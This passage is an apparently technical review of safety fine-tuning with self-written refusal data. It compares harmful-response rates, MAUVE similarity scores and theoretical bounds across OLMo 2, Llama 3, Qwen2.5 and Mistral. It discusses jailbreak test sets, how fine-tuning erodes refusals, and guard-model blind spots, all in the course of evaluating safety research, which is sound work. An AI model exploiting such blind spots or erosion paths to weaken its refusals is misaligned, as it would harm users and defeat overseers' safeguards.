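$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

The score is the area under the curve that the points form. The first coordinate falls when the dataset contains material that is rare in the corpus, and the second falls when the dataset lacks material found in the corpus. Two collections with identical fractions score 1.

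The constant *c* determines how much differences lower the score. Suppose the corpus is split evenly between two clusters and the dataset is split 90 to 10. At λ = 0.5, the point is about (0.79, 0.84) if *c* is 2, the value that Fang and colleagues used, and about (0.56, 0.65) if *c* is 5. A MAUVE score therefore means little by itself, but scores calculated with the same settings can be compared.

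Fang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and used the self-written data as it was before filtering and revision. These are the scores against OLMo 2's original corpus:

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written data | 0.455 | 0.646 |
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 |
| Average of the three public datasets | 0.293 | 0.244 |

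The scores varied by less than 0.01 between repetitions, so the self-written data is clearly closer to the corpus than the public datasets are. The response scores come from embedding each response together with its prompt. Adding the responses raised the score of the self-written data and lowered the public average, which suggests that OLMo 2 reproduces the corpus's style of answering better than its choice of prompts.

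The prompt score of 0.455 is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues describe the difference between the generated and original prompts as minimal, but 0.455 is far below 1. Some of the gap probably comes from the corpus's harmless prompts and unanswerable questions, since GR-SAP prompts the model only for requests that raised safety concerns. Scoring one random half of the corpus against the other would show how high a score is realistic.

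### Similarity and training value

A high MAUVE score doesn't prove that two datasets are nearly the same. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) shows that the KL divergence between the datasets' cluster distributions can never exceed the divergence between their text distributions, and is usually smaller, because it ignores all differences within a cluster. With the clusters fixed, a dataset could score a perfect 1 by repeating a single example from each cluster in the right proportions, even though it would be poor training data.

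The score also depends on what the embeddings capture. Pimentel and colleagues found that shuffling a text's sentences noticeably changed its cluster, while deleting every "a" and "the" made little difference. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that many kinds of language-model embedding work well but simpler comparisons of word sequences do not.

For safety data, the embeddings need to distinguish refusals from answers that comply, and they may not do so reliably when both concern the same subject. Embedding matches can be loose. Barbero and colleagues found that the closest training example to a harmless question about a film character was a creative-writing prompt with an instruction to leave out any refusal language. The similarity between the two was 0.80.

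The public datasets provide a more direct test of whether similarity predicts training value. BeaverTails and Aegis have almost the same prompt score, and BeaverTails has the higher response score. Yet OLMo 2's harmful-response rate was 14.01% after fine-tuning on BeaverTails and 2.53% after fine-tuning on Aegis. The scores did not predict this large difference in safety, though two datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

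When OLMo 2 "repeats" a request it supposedly refused, it may be recalling one from its training data or making up a new one of the same general kind. MAUVE also can't distinguish between these cases. The nearest-match search that Barbero and colleagues used could help tell them apart for the safety examples. If most of the examples turned out to be close copies, fine-tuning on self-written data would amount to replaying part of the original corpus.

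## The direct test against the original corpus

Only one published experiment seems to have compared fine-tuning a model on its original safety corpus with fine-tuning it on safety data it wrote itself. Fang and colleagues ran it as part of a larger comparison on four chat models (OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The harmful-response rate was slightly lower with the self-written data (0.50%) than with the original corpus (0.60%).

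They fine-tuned each model on five harmless tasks, one at a time. Two were maths tasks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The other three were multiple choice. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible ending for a sentence, in WinoGrande it picks the right word for a gap, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

Each run used between 7,168 and 10,240 training examples, depending on the task. Some runs used only task examples. In the rest, one example in ten was a safety example, taken from either the model's own data, Aegis or BeaverTails. For OLMo 2, the original alignment corpus was a fourth source, because OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original corpus is public. Fang and colleagues ran every combination three times, for a total of 255 runs, of which only 15 used an original corpus.

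After each run, WildGuard labelled the model's responses to prompts from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The model always gave its most probable response, so differences between repeated runs come from the training, not from random sampling of the answers.

### The result for OLMo 2

OLMo 2's harmful-response rate was 0.60% before fine-tuning. These are the rates afterwards, averaged over the five tasks and four test sets:

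| Safety examples mixed in | Harmful-response rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 0.05 |
| Original corpus | 0.60% | 0.10 |
| Self-written data | 0.50% | 0.04 |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 0.40 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 0.58 |

The original corpus returned the rate of harmful responses to its starting level. Self-written data brought it 0.10 percentage points below that, or one fewer harmful response per 1,000 prompts. Fang and colleagues call the difference marginal.

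The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average. For the original corpus it is 0.10, as large as the gap, so the gap looks as if it could easily be chance. However, each standard deviation in the table is the mean of five separate ones, one per task, so it describes how much a single task varies. An average over five tasks is steadier, because some of the ups and downs cancel out. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the original corpus's overall rate is

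$$\frac{\sqrt{0.04^2+0.08^2+0.11^2+0.13^2+0.12^2}}{5}\approx 0.045$$

The same calculation gives about 0.02 for self-written data. Combining the two gives 0.05, half the size of the gap. The difference is therefore probably not all chance, although three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The results for individual tasks show where it comes from:

| Fine-tuning task | Original corpus | Self-written data | Standard deviations (original, self-written) |
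|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78% | 0.62% | 0.04, 0.04 |
| MATH | 0.70% | 0.50% | 0.08, 0.03 |
| Mean of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA | about 0.51% | 0.46% | 0.11 to 0.13, 0.01 to 0.08 |

The gap on GSM8K is 0.16 points, four times the standard deviation of either source. The gap on MATH is 0.20 points, two and a half times the larger of the two standard deviations. On the other three tasks the gap averages about 0.04 points, well within the normal variation of the original corpus. The two maths tasks account for nearly three quarters of the overall difference.

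The maths tasks also have a different format. The model learns to write out its reasoning, whereas in the other three tasks it learns to output a single letter. Five tasks are too few to tell whether self-written data has an advantage whenever the new task involves long answers, whether it has one only when the task involves maths, or whether the pattern is a coincidence.

### Little room above zero

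OLMo 2 is a poor model for detecting a difference between two good sources of safety data because its rate of harmful responses is already close to zero, a problem statisticians call a floor effect. Fine-tuning without safety data raised that rate by only 0.35 points, and adding the original corpus reversed the whole increase. Even flawless safety data could have lowered the rate by no more than 0.60 points beyond what the original corpus achieved. Mistral's rate rose by 8.29 points, which would have left far more room to detect a difference, but its original corpus isn't public.

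Three of the four test sets left almost no room for improvement. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 responded harmfully to 0.20% of the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.33% from BeaverTails, 0.41% from WildGuardMix and 1.45% from WildJailbreak. After Fang and colleagues trained it on GSM8K with self-written data, its rate was 1.67% on WildJailbreak and averaged 0.62% over all four sets, so the other three must have averaged about 0.27%. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how OLMo 2 handles WildJailbreak's prompts.

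A floor effect makes improvements hard to detect, but the tests could still show damage. The harm from Aegis and BeaverTails was easy to see in OLMo 2, so a similar drop would have been visible if self-written data had been much worse than the original corpus. The experiment is therefore good evidence that using self-written data did not worsen OLMo 2's results on these tests, but much weaker evidence that it improved them.

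The fine-tuning also used a low learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁶. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, and used a rate five times as high to minimize it. The models in that study were much smaller than OLMo 2, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a higher rate here would probably have done more damage and left more for the two kinds of safety data to repair.

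OLMo 3, whose training data is also public, may leave more room for safety to improve. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results for twelve of its 7-billion-parameter versions on two safety tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. After supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary chat version gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the prompts on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate. For the version trained to reason at length, the rates were 8.9% and 13.8%. Some of the increase over OLMo 2 may come from the use of different tests.

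### A shared judge, familiar prompts and no measure of over-refusal

The experiment used WildGuard to find the unsafe responses in the self-written data, which the model then revised, and later to judge the fine-tuned models. If WildGuard wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful response, those responses stay in the self-written data, the model learns to produce them, and WildGuard accepts them again in the final test. This favours self-written data, because the Allen Institute did not build the original corpus around WildGuard's verdicts.

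Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with a second guard model, Llama Guard 3, on the four models before fine-tuning. Both ranked the models in the same order of safety, but their rates for OLMo 2 differed by more than 0.10 points on three of the four test sets. On WildGuardMix's prompts, for example, WildGuard gave a rate of 0.41% and Llama Guard 3 gave 0.81%. A different guard model could plausibly have eliminated or doubled the gap between the original corpus and self-written data.

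The choice of test sets favours the original corpus. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supplied most of OLMo 2's safety examples, and their makers also produced two of the four test sets, so training on the original corpus prepares a model for prompts of a similar style. Self-written data did at least as well despite this disadvantage. But OLMo 2 had already learned from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix before the experiment, and its self-written data may partly reproduce them. Prompts from unrelated sources would test both kinds of training data more fairly.

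Fang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, which is a more serious omission. They measured accuracy on the five tasks, but a model can keep its accuracy while refusing many more harmless requests. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Mistral's over-refusal rose sharply while its task scores hardly changed. Their recipe was similar to Fang and colleagues', with 500 examples from WildJailbreak for every 5,000 task examples. Over-refusal rose even though three in ten of the safety examples were helpful answers to harmless prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) write more generally that models that learn to refuse from harmful requests paired with refusals also reject harmless ones.

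Over-refusal matters for this comparison because the two sources probably contain different shares of refusals. About half of WildJailbreak, as published, consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers, included to discourage over-refusal. Fang and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 only for requests it would refuse. If the two datasets are the same size, the self-written one is likely to contain more refusals. That alone could lower the harmful-response rate slightly, but any increase in over-refusal would appear only in a test with harmless prompts.

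### Why public datasets did worse

Developers who can't get the original corpus usually turn to public data, so the results for Aegis and BeaverTails matter more in practice than a gap of 0.10 points. Qwen2.5's rate was 16.41% after fine-tuning on the task alone. Adding BeaverTails raised it to 42.21% and had a similarly harmful effect on Llama 3. Adding Aegis lowered the rate for every model except OLMo 2.

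Results from the public datasets also varied more between runs. With Llama 3, the average standard deviation was 2.05 points for Aegis and 2.14 for BeaverTails, compared with 0.26 for self-written data. On GSM8K, the standard deviation for Aegis reached 4.64. A developer who fine-tunes a model once could get a much better or worse result than the average.

Mistral was the exception to the general success of self-written data. Its harmful-response rate was 13.68% with self-written data and 12.81% with Aegis, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Self-written data also made Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande and MedQA lower and less consistent. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 8.49 points on WinoGrande and 3.75 on MedQA, compared with 0.94 and 0.24 when Mistral trained without safety data. With BeaverTails, the standard deviation on WinoGrande was even higher, at 16.95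 points, so the instability may have more to do with Mistral than with who wrote the data.

BeaverTails probably does harm because many of its "safe" responses answer the request instead of refusing it. If someone asks how to get revenge on a neighbour and the response suggests a calm conversation, an annotator would rightly label the response safe. A model trained on many such pairs learns to start answering hostile requests, but some of those requests have no harmless answer.

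BeaverTails has few refusals to counteract this. The method in *Representation Noising* (2024) needs a refusal for every harmful question, so researchers had to generate the refusals with Llama-2-7b-chat and check them with a classifier. The dataset from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs also has a misleading label. Pham and colleagues found that its 2,483 "safe" examples mix refusals with responses that comply safely.

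Experiments with ordinary instruction data support this explanation. *DataShield* scores each training example by how far it shifts a model's internal activations in the direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from a harmless dataset badly weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples could make models safer than the released versions. A safe response that complies with a hostile request would probably score high.

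Aegis needs a different explanation, because it raised the harmful-response rate of only OLMo 2, the safest of the four models. Many of its responses came from a relative of Mistral, the most permissive model, and imitating them may have made OLMo 2 more permissive. However, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were also much stricter than Mistral, and Aegis lowered their harmful-response rates, so the source of the responses doesn't explain the results by itself.

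Text from another source can also do damage even when its content is fine. Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama 3.2 model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tried to preserve its general knowledge by replaying text from OLMo 3's pre-training data. Under ordinary training, the model forgot more with this replay than without it. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text on top of the new task. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the effects of safety data, because Aegis was unfamiliar to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and still made both safer.

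### Two explanations for the slight advantage

Fang and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the self-written data did slightly better than the original corpus. One is that the self-written data includes revised responses. These replace the model's own failures with refusals, so the model trains on requests it handles badly. The original corpus is not tailored to one model's weaknesses.

The other is that the model wrote the data, so the examples are closer to what it would normally produce. Training on them should therefore change its existing behaviour less than training on text by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

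The experiment can't show which reason is right, because the two datasets differ in both respects. They also have different prompts and probably different shares of refusals, either of which could produce a small advantage on its own. Revision can hardly have contributed much for OLMo 2, whose rate was 0.55% when Fang and colleagues left out the unsafe responses and 0.50% when they revised them.

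### Other comparisons with a disclosed corpus

No one seems to have repeated the safety comparison on another model or in another research group. Several experiments have compared a model's own text with its real training data, but they measured general abilities instead of refusals.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found a larger advantage for self-written text. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an early base model with public pre-training data, on maths problems. To preserve its other abilities, they mixed in either 400,000 samples of that pre-training data or text the model generated from an empty prompt. OLMo-1B averaged 29.50 on four sets of general benchmarks before fine-tuning and 23.55 after fine-tuning on maths alone. Mixing in the pre-training data raised the latter average to 24.73, and mixing in the model's own text raised it to 28.24.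 The model also learned more maths with its own text, scoring 29.34% on GSM8K against 15.09% with the pre-training data.

The result is less general than the averages suggest. Bansal and Sanghavi tried several quantities of self-written text and reported the best result. With the same quantity as the real data, the average was 27.38. More importantly, almost all of the advantage came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where self-written text scored 23.19 and real data scored 10.69. On the other three sets, the scores differed by less than one point. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that the real data did worse because web text is noisy and varied. A curated set of refusals is less noisy and less varied, so their explanation gives little reason to expect the same advantage for safety data.

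Marek and colleagues found that a model's own text prevented forgetting as well as its real pre-training data did. They pre-trained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web text, so they knew exactly what the original data was. They then fine-tuned it on maths text while penalizing changes in its predictions on replayed text.

The experiment by Barbero and colleagues is closer in one respect, because it used OLMo 2 and its real fine-tuning data. The model trained on extracted examples did better on GSM8K than one trained on the original data (78.5% against 73.8%) but worse on MATH (17.1% against 20.8%). However, Barbero and colleagues were training a chat model from the beginning, not protecting a finished one from later fine-tuning. The extracted data contained about 850 million tokens, against 1.3 billion in the original.

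A developer with access to both kinds of data can use them together. Drayson (2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*) did this when adding Welsh and other skills to Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose training datasets NVIDIA has published. In trials on a smaller Nemotron model, self-written examples restored most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions (its score rose from 86.1% to 88.2%, compared with 88.7% originally), but not its lost maths ability. Drayson therefore added some of NVIDIA's original instruction data to the final mixture. Drayson did not compare the two sources under equal conditions.

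None of the replayed data in that project was specifically about safety, yet the finished model completed slightly fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out malicious instructions. With reasoning switched off, the rate fell from 78.6% to 73.4%. Nemotron 3 Super's rate is far enough above zero that a test like this could show a difference between original and self-written safety data.

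## What the mathematics predicts

Theory suggests that self-written data can protect refusals nearly as well as the original corpus, but gives no reason to expect it to do better. Fang and colleagues support their method with two theorems, one about how far self-written data is from the original corpus and one about how much safety a model can lose during fine-tuning. Separate work on models that learn from their own outputs shows why it matters whether anyone filters or revises those outputs before training.

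### Splitting the mismatch into prompts and responses

One can treat a dataset as a process that draws a prompt *x* and then a response *y* to it. In the original corpus, the prompt has probability $D_s(x)$ and the response has probability $\mu_s(y|x)$. In self-written data, these probabilities are $\hat D(x)$ and $P_\theta(y|x)$, where $P_\theta$ is the released model with weights θ. Call the two datasets $C_s$ and $\hat C$. The probability of a whole example is the product of its two parts, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence between the datasets is

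$$\sum_{x,y} D_s(x)\,\mu_s(y|x)\left[\log\frac{D_s(x)}{\hat D(x)}+\log\frac{\mu_s(y|x)}{P_\theta(y|x)}\right]$$

The logarithm on the left doesn't depend on the response, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. Summing over responses therefore splits the divergence into a prompt term and a response term, which add up to the total:

$$K_{\text{prompt}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_s\|\hat D),\qquad K_{\text{response}}=\sum_x D_s(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_s(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

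The prompt term measures how much the prompts differ. The response term measures how much the corpus's responses differ from the model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over the corpus's prompts.

Suppose half the corpus's prompts are plain harmful requests and half are jailbreaks, while the self-written prompts are 80% plain and 20% jailbreaks. The prompt term is then 0.223. Suppose also that the corpus refuses 90% of both kinds, while the model refuses 90% of the plain requests but only 50% of the jailbreaks. The response term is the average of 0 and 0.368, or 0.184, so the total is 0.407. Jailbreaks get half the weight in that average, even though they make up only 20% of the self-written prompts, because the average is over the corpus's prompts.

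Fang and colleagues call the prompt term minimal, based on the MAUVE score of 0.455. They call the response term negligible because language models have strong representational power, but they didn't measure the term. Representational power makes it possible for a model to learn the corpus closely, but doesn't show that it did. A negligible response term is most plausible for the version of OLMo 2 they used, because supervised fine-tuning directly reduces this term. It is less plausible for a model that later went through RLHF, which can move its responses away from the supervised examples.

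Small differences also add up over a long response. If the divergence between the corpus and the model averages 0.01 per token, the divergence for a 200-token refusal is 2. Fang and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to convert divergences into *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Under the inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For a divergence of 2, that limit is 1, which is already the maximum possible distance, so the inequality provides no information.

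A researcher could check the assumption for OLMo 2, since its weights and corpus are public. The model's average loss on the corpus's responses equals the response term plus a non-negative quantity that reflects how varied those responses are, so the loss would give an upper limit on the response term.

The assumption that the response term is negligible also conflicts with the suggestion that self-written data has a slight advantage because it is closer to the model's own outputs. The response term is the distance between the original responses and the model's own, so if it is negligible, closeness can't explain much of the advantage. A term large enough to explain the advantage would weaken the argument that self-written data is a faithful stand-in for the original data.

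### A limit on the safety lost

The second theorem comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They consider a developer who lacks the original corpus and mixes substitute safety data into the fine-tuning. Training looks for new weights θ′ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\,y\sim\mu_f}[-\log P_{\theta'}(y|x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D,\,y\sim\hat\mu}[-\log P_{\theta'}(y|x)]$$

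Here $D_f$ and $\mu_f$ are the prompts and responses of the new task, and $\hat D$ and $\hat\mu$ are those of the substitute safety data. For self-written data, $\hat\mu$ is the released model $P_\theta$. The weight λ equals *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the mixing ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 gives λ = 1/9.

The *safety gap* is the fine-tuned model's extra loss on the original corpus, compared with a perfect predictor of that corpus:

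$$G_s(P_{\theta'})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s,\,y\sim\mu_s}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y|x)+\log\mu_s(y|x)\big]$$

This isn't a harmful-response rate. A model that refuses every harmful request, but in different words from the corpus, still has a safety gap. The theorem limits the gap to

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)+\mathcal{O}\big(\mathrm{TV}(\hat D,D_s)\big)+\mathcal{O}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\mathrm{TV}(\mu_s,\hat\mu)\big)+\mathcal{O}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s\|\hat\mu)\big)$$

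TV is the total variation distance, and $\mathcal{O}(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The 1/λ term accounts for the effect of the new task, which shrinks as the weight on safety data grows. The other three terms measure the mismatch between the substitute data and the original corpus.

If the substitute is the original corpus, all three mismatch terms are zero and only the 1/λ term remains. Any other dataset has the same 1/λ term plus mismatches that can't be negative. The theorem can therefore justify the claim that self-written data is nearly as good as the original corpus, provided the mismatches are small, but not the claim that it is better. It doesn't prove that self-written data is worse either, because it gives only an upper bound on the gap.

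The upper limit is also very high. In the proof, the 1/λ term is $2C_p/\lambda$, where $C_p$ is the largest possible size of the logarithm of a response's probability. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, this term is 18$C_p$. But the gap can never be larger than $C_p$, since it is an average of such logarithms minus a quantity that can't be negative. The limit rules something out only when λ exceeds 2, which means more than two thirds of the training data must be safety examples. At realistic ratios, the theorem identifies quantities that may matter but doesn't predict how much safety a model will lose.

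Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B. They first trained the base model on Orca, a general instruction dataset that stood in for the original corpus. They then fine-tuned the model on other data with one of three datasets mixed in. Replaying Orca itself gave the smallest gap. A version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers, gave the second smallest, and a version with the same prompts but answers from an older OpenAI model gave the largest. This ordering fits the theorem. However, they calculated the gap on Orca's own training examples, which favours replaying Orca, and they did not count harmful responses.

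Their theory also covers performance on the new task. The extra loss there is at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x))$$

where the sum includes only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. Harmful requests and maths problems have no prompts in common, so the predicted cost is zero. Most of the accuracy losses in the experiments by Fang and colleagues were indeed under one percentage point. But Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 82.35% without safety data to 73.09% with self-written data. The proof assumes that a model can learn the task on the task's prompts and the safety data on all others, without interference. Real models use the same weights for both.

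The theorem is also limited because it describes weights that exactly minimize the training objective, wherever training began. Actual fine-tuning starts from the released model and takes a limited number of small steps. This difference matters especially for self-written safety data because the released model also wrote that data, which affects the first step.

### Why unedited responses can only pull a model back

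At the start of fine-tuning, a model's own unedited responses teach it nothing on average. Training changes the weights according to the *gradient* of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest; each step goes the opposite way. Suppose the model writes responses to a prompt *x* and nobody filters or edits them. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, a study of coding models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs, show that the expected gradient is

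$$-\sum_y P_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y|x)=-\nabla_\theta\sum_y P_\theta(y|x)=-\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first step works because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and this denominator cancels the $P_\theta$ in front. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The result holds only on average. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite set of sampled responses still produces random noise, whose variance halves when the number of responses doubles. Training on the model's full probabilities instead of sampled words would remove this noise.

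Once the new task has changed the weights, the average gradient from the safety data is no longer zero. Apart from a constant, the expected loss on the model's old responses is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the released one, which is smallest when the two models behave identically. Training on unedited self-written data therefore pulls the model back toward its original behavior as it moves away.

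A simplified model with only two possible responses, refusing and complying, shows the size of the pull. Let *z* be the refusal logit, the raw score that the model turns into a refusal probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Let *p* be the share of refusals in the safety data. The loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Since *q* changes with *z* at the rate *q*(1 − *q*), the gradient of the loss is

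$$\frac{dL}{dz}=-p(1-q)+(1-p)q=q-p$$

The same rule holds for any number of outcomes: *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) derives a gradient equal to the predicted probability of each outcome minus its frequency in the data. Suppose the released model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning has lowered this to 70%. The gradients on the refusal logit are:

| Current refusal probability | Unedited data, *p* = 0.90 | Only refusals, *p* = 1.00 |
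|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.90, as released | 0 | −0.10 |
| *q* = 0.70, after erosion | −0.20 | −0.30 |

A negative gradient means that training makes refusals more likely. Training on the unedited data stops raising the refusal probability once it returns to 0.90, while training on data made up entirely of refusals keeps raising it towards 1.

The new task also pushes the refusal logit down throughout training, so unedited data usually can't restore the starting point completely. If the task's gradient is a constant 0.01 and the mixing ratio is 0.1, the effects of the task and the safety data balance when 0.01 + (*q* − *p*)/9 = 0, or *q* = *p* − 0.09. The model then settles at a refusal probability of 0.81 with unedited data and 0.91 with only refusals, compared with 0.9 at the start.

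Experiments with unedited data fit this prediction only roughly. OLMo 2 ended close to its starting rate of harmful responses, but Llama 3 ended hardly better than with no safety data, so the pull on it was weak. This may be because the pull is strongest on prompts similar to those in the data. Much of Llama 3's loss of safety was on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which the prompts it wrote may seldom resemble.

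Apart from sampling effects and noise, a model can become safer than it was at the start only if something changes the data. A guard model can discard the responses that comply, which raises *p* from 0.90 to 1.00. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove a more general version: when a model learns to match its own accepted responses, it becomes more likely to produce an acceptable one. Revision replaces unsafe responses with refusals, and an instruction to refuse makes the model generate fewer unsafe responses. All of these methods add information that the model's ordinary responses lack, from either the guard model's verdicts or the instruction.

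None of this favours self-written data over the original corpus. If every harmful request in the corpus is paired with a refusal, the corpus also has a *p* of 1.00, and training on it moves the model just as far beyond the model's starting point.

### Sampling settings

The zero-gradient result holds only when responses are sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely responses even more likely. At 0.8, which Fang and colleagues used for responses, a model that would refuse 90% of the time at temperature 1 refuses about 94% of the time if the choice depends on a single token. The gradient at the start of training is then −0.04 instead of zero, so even unedited data makes this model slightly safer. But a model that would refuse only 30% of the time at temperature 1 refuses about 26% of the time at 0.8, so training on its own data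 makes it less safe.

Fang and colleagues also limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the single-token example, a model that refuses more than about 91% of the time would then never comply. This could explain some of the benefit of unedited data for a very safe model like OLMo 2.

Long and colleagues found effects of this kind in code generation. With the same two sampling settings, they trained a small Qwen coding model on its own unfiltered programs for five rounds. The share of attempts that passed the tests rose from 37.94% to 41.45%, but the average number of different correct solutions in 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5. With a temperature of 1.5 and a narrower choice of tokens during data generation, the pass rate fell by 1.85 points. They ran each version only once. They also averaged the loss over the length of each example,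 which itself breaks the conditions for a zero gradient, so sampling settings may not explain all the change.

### The closest safe target

If the data has to differ from the model's ordinary responses, a natural aim is to keep the difference as small as possible. In *THINKSAFE*, a method for making reasoning models safer with self-written data, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) work out which safe data requires the smallest change.

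Suppose a guard model accepts some responses to a prompt and rejects the rest. Let α be the probability that it accepts a response from the released model. Removing the rejected responses and scaling up the others to total 1 gives the model's own filtered distribution, $P_\theta^+$. On accepted responses, $P_\theta$ equals α times $P_\theta^+$. For any distribution *R* that contains only accepted responses, it follows that

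$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R\,\|\,P_\theta)=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R\,\|\,P_\theta^+)$$

The −log α term is the smallest divergence from the model that a target can have if it never gives a rejected response, and it is the same whoever writes the data. The remaining term is zero only if *R* is the model's own filtered distribution, which is therefore the closest safe target. If Mistral's harmful-response rate of 37.25% applied equally to every prompt, the minimum divergence would be 0.47. For OLMo 2, at 0.60%, it would be 0.006, so a safe target for OLMo 2 can be almost identical to the model's current behavior.

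Sampling from this target takes many attempts when a model rarely refuses. If the guard accepts one response in 20, a developer needs about 20 attempts for each usable example. Lee and colleagues therefore use *refusal steering*. They add an instruction to refuse while the model writes its responses to harmful prompts, then leave the instruction out of the training data. Steering produces more acceptable responses, but it also changes which acceptable responses are common.

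Suppose a model gives a curt refusal 10% of the time, an explained refusal 30% and a harmful answer 60%. Filtering out the harmful answers leaves 25% curt refusals and 75% explained ones. If steering instead produces half curt refusals, half explained ones and no harmful answers, the extra divergence from the filtered distribution is 0.14. A teacher model whose refusals are 90% curt would add 0.95, so the steered data is much closer to the filtered distribution. But a teacher whose refusals are 30% curt would add less than 0.01, and its data would be closer than the model's own steered responses.

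Lee and colleagues state the general condition for data that also includes harmless prompts, which the model answers without steering. Let η be the share of harmful prompts. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and *H* the extra divergence that steering causes. Self-written data is closer on average than the teacher's data when

$$(1-\eta)\,G_b+\eta\,G_h>\eta\,H$$

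They also prove that *H* can't exceed the average of log(1 + *V*). *V* measures how unevenly steering changes the probabilities of different accepted responses, and it is zero if steering multiplies them all by the same factor. If the left side of the condition is larger than η times this average, the self-written data must be closer. Lee and colleagues did not measure *V* or the three divergences directly. They report that the self-written responses have lower perplexity than teachers' responses, but perplexity also falls when responses are less varied.

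Harmless prompts make the condition easier to satisfy, because the model's own answers to them add no extra divergence while a teacher's usually do. GR-SAP is meant to generate only requests that the model should refuse. If all its prompts are harmful, η is 1, and self-written data is closer to the original corpus only if the model's steered refusals differ less from its unsteered ones than a teacher's refusals do.

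GR-SAP has a different advantage. It uses a refusal instruction only for responses that the guard model has flagged. In the example above, replacing only the harmful 60% with steered refusals makes the final data 40% curt and 60% explained. The extra divergence is about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for steering every response.

### Why closeness does not guarantee safety or capability

The released model is the closest possible target, but copying it perfectly would reproduce all its unsafe behaviour. A target therefore has to be safe as well as close, and in this theory "safe" means only that a guard model accepts the response. If the guard model misses some kind of harmful response, the closest safe target still includes it.

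The safety guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove doesn't depend on who wrote the data. If the divergence between the filtered target and the fine-tuned model is δ, the guard rejects a response from the model with probability at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, or about 5% when δ is 0.05. The same limit applies when the filtered responses come from a teacher. Data closer to the model's own outputs may be easier to learn, which would make δ smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

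The guarantee for capability is weaker still. On harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues show that the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most

$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

Even if the guard accepts 99% of the original responses and δ is 0.02, accuracy could change by up to 11 percentage points. This limit applies only to harmless prompts like those used in training, since a small divergence on the training data doesn't limit how much accuracy could change on new kinds of prompts.

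## Tests that change who writes the responses

Training a model on safety data in its own words seems to reduce its reasoning ability less than training it on safety data in another model's words. The evidence that it also makes the model safer is weaker. In most of the experiments that found a safety advantage, the self-written responses also contained firmer refusals or were selected differently.

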